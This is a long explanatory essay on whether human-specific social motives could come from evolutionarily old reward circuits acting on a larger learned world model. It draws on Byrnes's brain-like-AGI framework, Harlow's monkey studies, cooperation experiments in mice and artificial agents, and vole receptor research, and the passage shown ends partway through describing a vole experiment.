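# Can inherited animal drives and a larger learned world model produce human-specific social motives?

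## The question and the background it needs

Human social motives are wants that concern other people, such as wanting to be well thought of, to see things shared fairly and rules kept, and to spare strangers from suffering. Other apes also live in groups and help one another, but they behave differently from even small children on several of these points. Researchers disagree about what changed in the human lineage to cause these differences.

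*Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations* (Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello, 2012) tested whether children and chimpanzees steal less when watched. Each 5-year-old got a sheet with five shapes to cover and only four stickers. The missing star was within reach on a second sheet, which belonged to a child who would play later. Children took it in 24% of cases when alone and in 4% when an unfamiliar child watched from a metre and a half away. Fourteen chimpanzees did a rough equivalent, in which pulling a rope moved food out of a low-ranking neighbour's reach. They pulled it in 23% of cases when unobserved and in 20% with a high-ranking male in full view, which is not a reliable difference.

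The two tasks are only loosely matched. The chimpanzees could not eat what they took away, so their act was closer to spite than to theft. Also, a null result from fourteen animals does not rule out a small effect. Engelmann and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast. Chimpanzees may be unable to think that someone is judging them, or they may think it but not care. The researchers lean towards a mixture of the two.

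A child who leaves the star alone needs some grasp of what the watcher will think, and must also care about it. Old reward signals, the kind that make pain bad and food good for any mammal, may be enough to produce this concern once they act on a brain that can represent reputations, rules and people far away. Or evolution may have had to build new circuitry or adjust existing circuitry.

### Two subsystems

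The most explicit case for old signals relies on a division of the brain that Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, described in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (2022, last revised January 2026). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) His learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He holds that its outputs are useless at birth and improve through learning within a lifetime. The main thing it learns is the world model, a store of concepts and predictions about things, people and oneself, located mainly in the cortex.

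The steering subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains circuits that the genome specifies for particular jobs. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an incoming bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes them run. Byrnes argues that such a reaction could not depend on the visual cortex. A mouse's cortex may learn to recognize dark shapes expanding overhead, but which neurons represent that pattern depends on the mouse's history, so the genome cannot wire them to anything in advance. The brainstem therefore needs its own, cruder visual system.

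Some steering circuits also train the rest of the brain by issuing primary rewards, which Byrnes also calls innate drives. These are signals of good or bad that don't have to be learned. Pain is the standard example. The desire to get out of debt, by contrast, develops from primary rewards together with what a person has learned about money and creditors, since the hypothalamus doesn't contain the concept of debt. How innate circuits can respond to learned concepts is the symbol grounding problem, and Byrnes's answer relies on components that learn to predict innate reactions.

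On this picture, similar learning machinery can produce very different animals. Byrnes gives the example of a squirrel whose brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human whose brainstem rewards high social status. He calls the example oversimplified, but it shows that the division leaves the main question open. Someone who accepts the division could still hold either that the human hypothalamus gained a status circuit after the split from chimpanzees or that it gained nothing.

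### How much of the brain learns from scratch

The division is Byrnes's own synthesis of other people's findings. Even a sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the theory as "far from validated in its details". Among these sources, the closest account in a peer-reviewed journal is *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain* (Leopold and Averbeck, 2022). It describes the hypothalamus as a tutor and the telencephalon (the cortex and its neighbours) as a student that gradually becomes the master. In this account, the hypothalamus drives a young animal to explore, play and seek out stimuli such as faces, and the resulting experience trains the telencephalon.

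Researchers disagree most about how far the cortex learns from scratch. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes uses the phrase to mean that a region's outputs help the animal no more often than chance until learning improves them. This claim is narrower than the blank slate, because the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the learning rates can all be innate. He would even accept 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex. Leopold and Averbeck's report that the telencephalon's basic connections are in place at birth in primates is therefore consistent with his claim, though an inborn cheat detector in the cortex would contradict it.

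Byrnes offers several arguments for the hypothesis. Regions of cortex that handle vision, language and planning look broadly alike, which makes sense if they apply similar learning procedures to different inputs. The cerebellum has some 50 billion granule cells, far too many for a genome of under a gigabyte to specify each connection, and if the fine wiring is random, downstream cells must learn to use it. Evidence from newborns is harder to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because babies also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Byrnes says most of his confidence comes from having assumed the hypothesis for years and kept finding explanations that satisfied him. That is a fair reason for him to keep working with it, but it gives other people little to check.

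His list of those who would reject the claim includes evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the mind has innate specialised modules, and researchers who liken evolution to the pretraining of a machine-learning model. He thinks his position is not far outside the mainstream, but he is unsure. If the critics are right, the cortex could also contain innate social machinery. A search confined to the hypothalamus and brainstem would then miss it, and we could not assume that the larger human cortex is simply room for a larger learned model.

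### Behaviour, means and motives

A person or animal can behave socially without wanting anything social, want something social as a means, or want it for its own sake. Engelmann and colleagues mention a cleaner fish, *Labroides dimidiatus*, that behaves more cooperatively in front of an audience, but a simple reflex might produce this behaviour. A shopkeeper who gives honest change because cheats lose customers wants a good name, but only for what it brings. Someone else may squirm at the thought of contempt from a stranger who can do nothing to them. If a motive is something a person or animal wants for its own sake, being well thought of is a motive only in this last case.

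A motive in this sense may be innate or learned, and it differs from a primary reward. The reward is a signal from a circuit, while the motive is what the animal ends up wanting after that signal has shaped its learning. A single signal could underlie several motives. Byrnes makes the same distinction between means and motive when he writes about ethics. In his view, someone who acts well to win allies does not count as wanting to act well, and he describes "high-functioning sociopaths" who can answer questions about honour correctly without being moved by it.

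Experiments often fail to separate these. In *Defining Social Reward*, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 384 studies of people and animals and noted that researchers disagree about which social rewards are primary. Some think infants come to value company because it brings food and shelter, while others think a happy face or a gentle touch is rewarding from the start. Studies of people also rely heavily on pictures, while studies of animals rely heavily on live contact. A finding that "social reward" works alike in rats and people may therefore be based on comparing people's responses to a photograph of a smile with rats' responses to play-wrestling.

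A motive can be "human-specific" in kind, in strength or in object. It is specific in kind if other apes have nothing like it, in strength if they have it weakly, and in object if they have the same want but never direct it at the things humans do. Chimpanzees put on dominance displays, apparently to impress others with their power, so Engelmann and colleagues thought their chimpanzees might steal more when observed. The chimpanzees did not, but the idea was sensible, because both species could share a wish to impress that attaches to power in chimpanzees and to good character in humans.

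### Three views

On the conserved-drive view, human-specific motives come from primary rewards that humans share with other mammals, acting on a larger world model. Human motives would then differ from those of other mammals mostly in what they are directed at. Byrnes gives the most detailed candidate mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024; third preprint version, May 2026). He proposes an innate circuit that makes a friend's apparent pleasure feel good, suggests that it is "plausibly present even in rodents", and argues that the wish to be liked emerges from the same circuit with no added parts. He says that his confidence falls as the article goes on, and this circuit comes in the later, more speculative half. He doesn't claim that every human social drive is evolutionarily old, so the conserved-drive view is a stronger thesis than the one he defends.

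Supporters of the new-circuit view hold that at least some of these motives need innate circuitry that other apes lack. Rule-following is a prominent case. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes says the prevailing theory is that humans genetically inherit cognitive and motivational mechanisms specialised for rules. She argues instead for a cultural-evolutionary account.

The retuning view lies between them. Its supporters think the circuits are old but that their strengths, triggers, receptors or timing changed in the human lineage. In Byrnes's sketch, for example, the jolt of arousal on recognising someone scales the reaction to how that person seems to feel. If that jolt grew larger in human ancestors, other people's opinions would have come to matter more without any new connections. Retuning is hard to distinguish from the views on either side, because a big enough change of trigger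 begins to look like a new circuit, and a small change of strength might go unnoticed beside the growth of the cortex.

### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence bear on the choice. The table gives what each view would lead one to expect in its plainest form.

| Test | Conserved-drive view | New-circuit view | Retuning view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the motive fade when nothing else rewards it? | Yes, once the older rewards behind it stop | No | No, if the altered old reward still supports it |
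| Does it appear in children before the relevant learning could have happened? | No, the concepts must come first | It can | An early form can, perhaps in infant apes too |
| Can a person lose it and keep their intelligence? | Yes, together with older motives that use the same reward | Yes, possibly alone | Yes, by degrees |
| Do related species with similar cortex differ in it? | No, given similar learning | Yes, in having it or lacking it | Yes, in strength, trigger or timing |

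Suppose a woman who returns lost wallets moves to a city where nobody knows her. If she had been honest only to earn a good name, the habit should fade. If it persists, all three views can explain it, because in Byrnes's sketch the social circuits can also respond to people she is only thinking about. She may still be getting the old reward by imagining her grandmother's approval. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to remove every other reward, including imagined ones.

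The age at which a social motive appears is weak evidence of whether it is inherited or learned. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* places attention-seeking, with a glimmer of pride at approval and shame at disapproval, in the first year of life. In *Early Reputation Management*, children as young as three were more generous after seeing images of eyes. Engelmann and colleagues had chosen 5-year-olds because children can first reason about what another person thinks of them at about that age, so the younger children's response may require less understanding than that team had assumed. Yet Byrnes points out that even a 3-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn. Late appearance is also weak evidence of learning, since sexual desire arrives in adolescence and hardly anyone concludes that people learn it from scratch.

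If someone lost social motives but kept their intelligence, that would count against the idea that clever animals become moral by thinking. It would do much less to separate the three views, since all of them put the reward outside the world model. A case where one motive vanished but supposedly related ones remained could help. But Byrnes argues that his single circuit can produce a person who craves admiration but has little compassion, depending on whether it usually fires when others are attending to that person. Interpreting a loss also depends on where the injury is. Byrnes cites a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions, as evidence that intelligence does not need the usual social drives. But he places the amygdala in the learning subsystem, so her case could reflect lost learning with the innate circuits intact.

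Comparing species is the clearest way to find out whether evolution can change a social drive while leaving the cortex much the same. Finding such a change between two rodent species would make it more credible that human drives were retuned or gained new circuitry, but it wouldn't show that either happened. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees matters most but is the worst controlled, because the two species differ in cortex as well as in motives. Byrnes gives the telencephalon as 87% of brain volume in humans and 79% in chimpanzees. Animals with similar brains can still learn different world models if they grow up differently. Experience can also change the steering side slightly. Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes an animal more aggressive after it has won many fights, so a difference between two groups of adults need not be genetic.

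The tests provide stronger evidence in combination. It would be very hard to reconcile the conserved-drive view with a motive that persists without support, appears before its concepts, can disappear while older motives remain, and varies between species with matched brains and rearing. A motive that appears only after its concepts and always disappears together with an older motive would favour the view.

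### Why designers of a brain-like AGI would care

A brain-like AGI would use learning and motivation algorithms similar to the brain's, so its designers would have to choose its primary rewards. Byrnes expects them by default to include what the system needs to become capable, such as curiosity, and to leave out the drives behind sympathy and guilt, because nobody knows how those work. In *Social drives 1* he suggests that reverse-engineering them could help with alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its designers intend. If the conserved-drive view is right, circuits that neuroscientists can trace in mice might supply most of a steering specification, meaning a description of innate reward circuits exact enough to program. If humans needed new circuits, a faithful copy of the mouse's would lack the parts that make people care about strangers or fairness. If evolution instead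 retuned the old circuits, the copy would have those parts but with the wrong settings. All this assumes that AGI will be brain-like. Byrnes thinks it will be and that large language models will not get there. As Asterisk notes, many AI researchers disagree, and if they are right, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

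## How an old reward signal could come to serve a new motive

On the conserved-drive view, a reward that evolution supplied for one purpose ends up behind a want for something quite different. Ordinary value learning can do part of this. Psychologists have studied it for decades in animals that learn that a bell or a light predicts food. The animal keeps an estimate, V, of how good the cue is, and after each encounter the estimate moves part of the way towards the reward, r, that actually came:

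V becomes V + a(r − V)

The learning rate, a, lies between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the animal received and what it expected.

Suppose a small child's grandfather brings a sweet on every visit. The sweet counts as r = 1, a is 0.2 and V starts at 0. After one visit V is 0.2, after two it is 0.36, and after ten it is about 0.89. By then the child is delighted when the doorbell rings, before seeing any sweet. If the grandfather now stops bringing sweets, r is 0 and V loses a fifth of its value with each visit. It falls to 0.71 after one visit and to about 0.10 after ten.

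This is why a want that comes entirely from other rewards should fade when those rewards stop. In everyday life, though, they seldom stop completely. If the sweet comes on one visit in five, V hovers around 0.2 instead of falling to zero, and a good reputation probably brings other rewards at least that often for most people. Animals also retain more than the equation predicts, since a response that has died out often returns after a rest.

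### Predictors that trigger what they predict

Byrnes adds a component that could make a derived want last much longer. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes small groups of neurons, mostly in the amygdala and neighbouring regions, that each learn to predict one innate reaction from the current state of the world model. Each of these learned predictors then adjusts according to whether the steering subsystem produces the reaction a moment later. Someone whose brainstem reacts to skittering spiders therefore comes to feel jittery at the word "spider", at a cobweb, or on hearing that there is a spider behind him.

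He feels jittery in these cases because the predictor's output can set off the reaction by itself. Byrnes calls this "defer-to-predictor mode" and compares it to a self-fulfilling prophecy. It slows or prevents unlearning when rewards stop, because r in the equation now stands for the reaction that occurred, whatever caused it. If the predictor's own output caused the whole reaction, the forecast was correct, the error is zero and nothing is unlearned. If the output produces 90% of the reaction it forecasts (an illustrative figure), V loses 2% at each unrewarded encounter instead of the earlier 20%, and falls from 0.89 to 0.73 after ten encounters.

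The steering subsystem can't defer forever, or no child would get used to a babysitter. Byrnes works through roughly this case in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, last revised March 2025). A brainstem detector responds to an unfamiliar adult and by default triggers fear. The child's predictors learn to predict fear around this person, so the fear continues at the next meeting. But if the stranger stays, is kind and brings out a toy, other brainstem circuits detect that nothing bad has happened, and other predictors begin to predict play. The child relaxes, and the fear predictor finally receives an error signal that corrects it.

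Learning can also stop because the learning rate drops to zero. A gosling becomes attached to whatever suitable object it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, usually its mother but sometimes a boot. Byrnes suggests that a crude visual detector trains a "mommy" predictor during those hours and that the error signal then shuts off permanently. He similarly suggests that predictors keep producing outputs while a person daydreams but don't update. So the woman who returns wallets in a strange city could keep feeling her grandmother's imagined approval without learning that no approval is coming.

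All this helps the conserved-drive view explain motives that persist, but also makes it harder to test. A derived want could last for any length of time with enough deferral or a low enough learning rate, and Byrnes gives no values for either. Until someone measures them, a motive that persists after its rewards stop is only modest evidence against the view.

### The symbol grounding problem

A learned predictor needs a signal to learn from. For spiders, a crude detector in the brainstem provides that signal. Social life is harder, as an example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* shows. An acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics which implies that she thinks her listener is stupid, and he feels hurt. On Byrnes's account, the hurt comes from an innate circuit. But the listener's cortex had to learn who Rita is, what her words mean and what they imply about him, so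 the genome could not have wired those patterns to that circuit.

A learning algorithm alone can't explain the connection, because it needs a signal that marks its answers right or wrong. To supply that signal, some other part of the brain would have to work out that an insult had occurred. The coarse layout of the cortex is not enough either. The genome might fix which region handles speech, but the same regions process the news that Xiu finds you attractive and the news that Fang does, and you could react completely differently to each.

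Byrnes admits that a critic could treat the puzzle as a reason to reject learning from scratch. If the cortex came with an innate concept of insult, the genome could wire that concept to a reaction and there would be nothing to explain. He persists partly because, given the rest of his model, he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. That argument depends on whether the rest of the model is right and whether he has missed an alternative.

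### A brief readout of someone else's feelings

His solution starts from the fact that people use overlapping concepts for their own feelings and other people's. The thought "his stomach is getting punched" shares some of its neural activity with "my stomach is getting punched". A predictor that has learned when to make a person cringe should therefore respond weakly when that person sees someone else get punched. The steering subsystem can use this response as a signal about someone else because it arrives on a line that already means "cringe".

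With continued learning, though, the overlap would tend to disappear. Each time the onlooker sees a punch and his own stomach is fine, r is 0, and the predictor learns to tell the two situations apart. To preserve the overlap, the brain has to control when the predictor learns, and *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes how it could do so.

Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices, a human gait and similar cues by switching on a common signal, which Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). Learned predictors also switch the flag on at the thought of a person who isn't there. The detectors also seize attention. If someone is daydreaming about a singer when a spider runs across the floor, their attention involuntarily shifts to the spider. The predictors then learn to associate the alarm with spiders and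 basement corners, not with pop music. A person coming into view seizes attention in the same way, so the cortex is then occupied with that person.

Byrnes proposes that the flag then briefly withdraws attention from signals from one's own body. The part of the cortex that represents bodily feelings is no longer tied to what one actually feels, so it represents whatever feeling fits the current thought about the other person. The relevant predictors learn only while attention is on one's own body, so they have been trained on one's own feelings. Now they respond to someone else's, and because they aren't learning at that moment, the mismatch doesn't train the response away.

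Byrnes gives the example of an employee with a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor of arousal uses what the employee sees, and it has learned that meetings with Zoe are stressful for him. Another uses the cortex's representation of feelings, and its output rises when Zoe herself seems stressed. The steering subsystem can therefore get separate signals for "this is stressful for me" and "she is stressed". Byrnes calls the latter a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary and lasts a fraction of a second. Ordinary empathy is slower, often takes effort, and ends with a person sharing the other's feeling. A transient simulation can just as easily lead to envy, as when a rival's happiness makes someone miserable.

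Byrnes holds that social instincts can react directly only to what another person seems to feel, not to what that person sees or believes. The steering subsystem has signals for pain, arousal and goosebumps, but none for things like saxophones. To explain fairness or rule-following this way, an abstract idea such as an unequal share or a broken rule would therefore have to reach the innate circuits through somebody's feelings, real or imagined.

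Byrnes describes the problem, the innate detectors and the learned predictors as "rock-solid in my mind". He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the readout, which he had been working on for a year or two. He calls the particular social instincts built on them much more speculative, and "oversimplified at best". These are one theorist's impressions of his own work, and he says he doesn't know where several of the parts are. He guesses that the flag is one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. He suggests looking for it by locating a detector, such as the one for faces, and studying each place it sends its output to.

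There is little direct evidence for the readout. Byrnes reports that he feels proud especially at the exact moment when he imagines a friend being impressed. But he warns that shifts of attention lasting a fraction of a second are hard to notice, even in hindsight, and that intuitions about them are unreliable. If so, introspection is weak evidence for a mechanism made of such shifts.

### The compassion/spite circuit

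The readout tells the steering subsystem that another person seems pleased or displeased. To turn this into a motive, Byrnes adds two more quantities. One runs from friend to enemy. When it is positive, the other person's pleasure feels good and their displeasure feels bad, which he identifies with compassion. When it is negative, the signs flip and produce spite and schadenfreude, pleasure at another's misfortune. The other quantity is the jolt of arousal on recognising someone, which reflects how much seems to be at stake with them. Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram, without an equation, but a product gives a simplified version of it:

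reward = arousal × friend-or-enemy value × perceived pleasure

Arousal runs from 0 to 1 and the other two terms from −1 to 1. Suppose a woman likes her neighbour and her boss equally, at 0.5, but meeting the boss produces arousal of 0.9 and meeting the neighbour only 0.3. If each seems quite pleased, at 0.8, the neighbour's pleasure is worth 0.12 to her and the boss's 0.36. If the boss seems equally displeased, at −0.8, that is worth −0.36. The same displeasure in a rival she dislikes, at −0.5, is worth +0.36 if the rival causes as much arousal as the boss.

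Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed, but the product can't represent this. The product is also zero for anyone who counts as neither friend nor enemy, which might include most strangers. And it doesn't explain what sets the friend-or-enemy value, which Byrnes expects many innate circuits to affect. One possibility he mentions is that people who bring good things, such as food when one is hungry, shift towards "friend".

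That possibility links the circuit back to value learning. At first, the child likes seeing the grandfather because of his sweets. If the value the child has learned to place on him also moves him towards "friend", the child begins to like seeing him happy, and this no longer depends directly on sweets. Ordinary value learning changed whose happiness was rewarding, but the reward for another's happiness had to be in the steering subsystem already. Byrnes later named this primary reward Sympathy Reward. He named the reward behind the wish to be liked Approval Reward, and traces it to the same circuit.

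*Neuroscience of human social instincts* tentatively suggests that rodents may have the circuit too, which would mean it is old. The paper cites an experiment by Márquez and colleagues (2015) in which rats helped other rats by choosing a particular arm of a T-shaped maze, and one by Bartal and colleagues (2014) in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they were friendly with. It notes that neither result requires the circuit, since happy rats might squeak in a particular way that other rats find rewarding to hear. It also reports no evidence of rats going out of their way to harm a rat they dislike, so rodents might have only the compassionate half of the circuit. The experiments make it more likely that some reward for another's good fortune is old, but they don't show that it works through a readout of feelings. A reward tied to a squeak would be of little use for caring about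 someone who makes no sound.

### How much has to be innate

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, defended a simpler account in an exchange with Byrnes. He thinks that one general learning system, driven by curiosity and empowerment, explains most human behaviour. Empowerment here means the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state of the world, or roughly how much its choices affect what happens. Someone choosing among four buttons has two bits of empowerment if each button has a different effect, and none if they all do the same thing.

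Status-seeking then needs no circuit of its own. A child learns a model of parents and friends, finds that they are the most powerful things within reach, and tries to influence them. Having status means having influence, so a system that seeks empowerment will also seek status. Cannell adds that hunger, thirst and similar drives fade once satisfied, so they couldn't provide enough signal to train a whole brain. He thinks the thrill of winning a bet comes from the general system.

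Byrnes disagrees about both curiosity and status. He argues that curiosity alone gives a learner no reason to focus on people. A curious learner could spend its life studying the colours of pebbles, or the endless patterns of a simple computer program run in its head, so he thinks humans also need an innate pull towards faces and speech. Cannell answers that babies are surrounded by talk and that any competent learner would model it, with or without a special detector. He also thinks empowerment avoids the problem, presumably because studying pebbles gives a learner little control over anything. Cannell's answer on this point seems fairly strong, at least for a baby who depends on other people for all its food and comfort.

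Byrnes has the stronger argument about status. He says he would be much happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than to learn the same of an obscure bureaucrat, even if the bureaucrat could do far more for his goals. Someone who wanted admiration only for the influence it brings should prefer the bureaucrat's. Byrnes also notes that people differ greatly in how much they crave admiration, and that some psychopaths seem not to crave it at all. He would expect such variation in an innate drive, as with sensitivity to pain, but not in a learned behavior as useful as scratching an itch with one's fingernails.

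Neither point is decisive. Famous people usually are influential, so a learned liking for their approval could spread to cases where approval is useless, and learned habits also vary between people. Still, chimpanzees are a problem for Cannell's account. Presumably they also have curiosity and a use for influence, so they should care about being judged if they understand that others are judging them. Engelmann and colleagues left open the possibility that chimpanzees understand this and don't care, which would be hard to explain with empowerment alone.

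Cannell and Byrnes disagree less than they appear to. Cannell accepts that anger at injustice has innate triggers and that altruism has an innate component, which mixes a learned model of what others want into one's own goals. Byrnes leans towards doubting that one innate reaction underlies schadenfreude, revenge and pride, but he is open to the idea. He also allows that the top two or three circuits might reproduce all the most noticeable features of human social life, with hundreds more supplying subtle details. If they do, the conserved-drive view requires only those few circuits to be old.

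Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who work on AI alignment, put even more weight on learning. In their 2022 shard theory, the genome supplies crude rewards such as the taste of sugar. Each reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it in that situation. The strengthened patterns build up into "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. A toddler who has enjoyed juice reaches for it when she sees it, and later, with a better world model, plans a trip to the kitchen. A person's values are their shards, and can be about things, such as juice or a friend, that no innate circuit could recognise.

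The idea of shards suggests another reason a derived want might last. An established value can lead a person to avoid the experiences that would weaken it. For example, someone who loves her children would refuse a drug that would make her stop loving them, however pleasant it was. The ten unrewarded trials in the equation may therefore never happen.

Byrnes shares most of shard theory's starting points, including a cortex that learns from scratch and a genome that can't point to learned concepts. How far the two accounts differ depends on which crude rewards shard theory assumes. If these are only things like sugar, warmth and pain, a child could come to dislike disapproval because it tends to come before the loss of a treat. As with the grandfather's sweet, the dislike should then fade unless something protects it. Harlow's infant monkeys clung to a cloth figure rather than the wire one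 that fed them, which also suggests that food is not enough to explain affection. If the rewards include one for how others seem to feel, shard theory and Byrnes's account become hard to tell apart. Shard theory leaves largely open which rewards are old, so it is compatible with all three views about human evolution.

### Mice and artificial agents that learned to cooperate

A study from the University of California, Los Angeles, shows that ordinary rewards can produce social behaviour. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice in pairs, with a transparent, perforated divider between them. Each mouse had already learned to poke its nose into a port for water. In the new task, both got water only if they poked within a set time of each other. The researchers shortened this time from 3 seconds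 to 1.5 and then to 0.75 over thirty daily sessions.

By the end of training, 76% of the 38 pairs coordinated better than chance. The mice began to go to the partner's side, wait near the port until the partner arrived, and push their noses towards each other at the divider just before using the port. This last behaviour increased by 159% over that time. When the researchers put in an opaque divider, performance fell and the waiting almost disappeared, so the mice had not simply learned a rhythm. Inhibiting the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in social decisions, also reduced cooperation, but it did not reduce the mice's interest in other mice.

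The same team trained pairs of artificial agents on a similar task in a small grid world. Each agent had its own neural network and learned to maximise this quantity:

reward = 4 × (correct trials) − 0.5 × (missed trials) − 0.1 × (steps taken)

A trial was correct if both agents reached their nose-poke locations within two time steps of each other and then went on to the water. The formula has no term for the partner's welfare, yet the agents learned to pause or step back when the partner was still far from its port. Each network also produced a running estimate of future reward, the counterpart of V. In agents trained to cooperate, this estimate rose when the partner poked, but only if the agent was within a step or two of its own port. In agents trained to drink independently, it stayed flat when the partner poked.

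Through value learning, the partner's action had acquired value for the agent, but only when it helped the agent get its own reward. UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* quotes the senior author, Weizhe Hong, on "fundamental computational principles underlying cooperation" that brains and AI share. The claim is reasonable if it is about how two individuals coordinate, but it doesn't show that the mice or the agents wanted anything for their partners.

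Several controls suggest that the mice had not come to care about their partners. Jiang and colleagues ran one version in which the first mouse got water whenever it poked, while the second got water only when the two poked together. The second mouse did no better than chance. The first could have helped by waiting and would have lost little, but evidently did not reliably do this. In another test, the researchers let one mouse of a trained pair drink freely beforehand. It then poked much less, and its thirsty partner went without water. The pairs that cooperated best also did no more sniffing, grooming or huddling in their home cage than other pairs.

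These results don't prove that mice are indifferent to one another. In the one-sided version, the first mouse had never needed to notice what its partner required. A mouse that has drunk its fill may also not understand that its poke lets the other one drink. Jiang and colleagues used the opaque divider and the altered reward rules to rule out solo timing, copying and coincidence, not to test for kindness. They took the free-drinking result as a sign that cooperation needs both partners to be motivated. But water is enough to explain what the mice did, and the agents' own reward was certainly enough to explain their behaviour. So elaborate social behaviour can come from a reward that has nothing social in it. Getting from there to a social motive takes a further step, which on Byrnes's account is a primary reward that depends on another's feelings.

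### The argument for the conserved-drive view

With these pieces, the case for the view runs as follows.

1. The genome specifies primary rewards, while people and other mammals learn their concepts of the social world within a lifetime.
2. Humans share with other mammals a primary reward that depends on how another individual seems to feel.
3. Learned predictors can attach this reward to anything the world model represents, including people who are absent.
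4. The human world model represents things that other apes represent poorly or not at all, such as reputations, rules and people far away.
5. Wants that arise in this way last long enough, without their original support, to count as motives.
6. **(The weakest premise.)** The shared reward, at the strength and with the triggers it has in other apes, is enough to produce the human motives once it acts on the larger world model.
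7. Therefore human-specific social motives need neither new innate circuits nor retuned old ones.

Premise 2 also lacks direct support, since nobody has found the circuit in any species. But neuroscientists could look for it in mice, and the helping rats are some reason to do so. Premise 6 is in a worse position because the mechanism gives no reason to believe it. A richer world model changes what feelings a person can attribute to others, and what those feelings can be about, but it doesn't determine how much they weigh against a sticker or a piece of food. In the simplified product, that weight depends on the arousal and friend-or-enemy terms, which no one has measured in humans or chimpanzees. If human ancestors had evolved twice the arousal on meeting one another, every social reward would have doubled, and premises 1 to 5 would still be true.

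## Animals that differ in a social drive more than in cortex

Other animals allow better controlled comparisons than humans and chimpanzees do. Some close relatives have similar brains but differ in a social motive, and in a few experiments researchers have changed the motive without manipulating the cortex.

### Infant monkeys and their cloth mothers

In the 1950s, most psychologists thought that the basic motives were hunger, thirst, pain, sex and little else. They considered an infant's love for its mother a "derived drive", learned by associating her with relief from hunger. Harlow (1958) pointed out in *The Nature of Love* that wants learned through association with food die out fairly quickly in the laboratory once the food stops, whereas attachment to a mother can last for life.

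To test the theory, he gave each of eight newborn rhesus macaques two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was a frame of wire mesh. Both gave off heat. Four of the infants got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire one. Over 165 days, a device recorded how long the infants spent on each mother.

Over time, the wire-fed infants responded less and less to the wire mother and more and more to the cloth mother. If feeding created affection, they should have grown fonder of the wire mother as they learned where the milk came from. In *Love in Infant Monkeys*, Harlow (1959) describes frightening the infants with a mechanical teddy bear that marched forward beating a drum. They overwhelmingly ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them. Four of the infants were also placed in an unfamiliar room, where they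 showed about half as much distress if the cloth mother was there. The wire mother did not calm them at all.

Harlow concluded that soft contact is rewarding in itself. A defender of the older theory could argue that the infants had learned to associate cloth with warmth, because they spent their first two weeks on a heating pad wrapped in a gauze diaper. But the wire mother was warm too, and Harlow reports that infants responded to cloth pads at one day old, which leaves little time for learning.

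Harlow took the surrogates away from the first four infants at about five and a half months and tested the infants for six more months. Their interest in the cloth mother hardly declined over that time. This is limited evidence of persistence, because in many of the tests they could still climb onto her and cling, which rewarded them from time to time. In other tests he put her inside a clear plastic box. The monkeys were upset at first but soon settled, and they played and explored almost as calmly as when they could touch her, so the sight of her had evidently become valuable in itself.

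The object an infant monkey loved did depend on learning. One infant spent its first 180 days with a surrogate whose head was a plain ball of wood. When Harlow replaced this surrogate with two that had painted faces, the infant turned the faces to the back to see only smooth wood, and did so again each time an experimenter turned them round. Later it pulled the heads off. Another four monkeys had no surrogate until they were 250 days old. They screamed and stayed away from the surrogates for a day or two, but within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour and a half on the wire one.

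So the derived-drive theorists had left contact comfort off their list of rewards, but this reward is not specific to humans. Harlow thought it had motivated affection in animals for a very long time. He admitted that he had no experimental data on its history, but he noted that other researchers had described the same need for contact in a chimpanzee. Children who won't sleep without a particular blanket seem to have it too.

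The same reasoning applies to human-specific motives. If people kept caring about their reputation after all rewards of food, safety and comfort had stopped, some other reward would have to be involved, but that reward could still be evolutionarily old. Supporters of the new-circuit view would need separate evidence that other apes lack it.

### Changing a vole's capacity to bond

Prairie voles, which are small rodents, form lasting pairs. A bonded male huddles with his mate and is aggressive towards unfamiliar females. Meadow voles are closely related and look much the same, but they live alone and mate with many partners. Both species have a receptor called V1a, which responds to vasopressin, a hormone that also carries signals in the brain. The gene for this receptor is more than 99% identical between vole species, but the receptor's distribution in the brain differs. Prairie voles have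 much more of it than meadow voles in the ventral pallidum, part of the forebrain's reward pathway.

In 2004, Lim, Wang and colleagues, in *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species*, used a virus to carry the prairie vole's receptor gene into the ventral pallidum of adult male meadow voles. This raised receptor levels there to about three times those in control animals, close to the level in prairie voles. Each male then lived with a receptive female for 24 hours, after which he had three hours to visit either her or an unfamiliar female.

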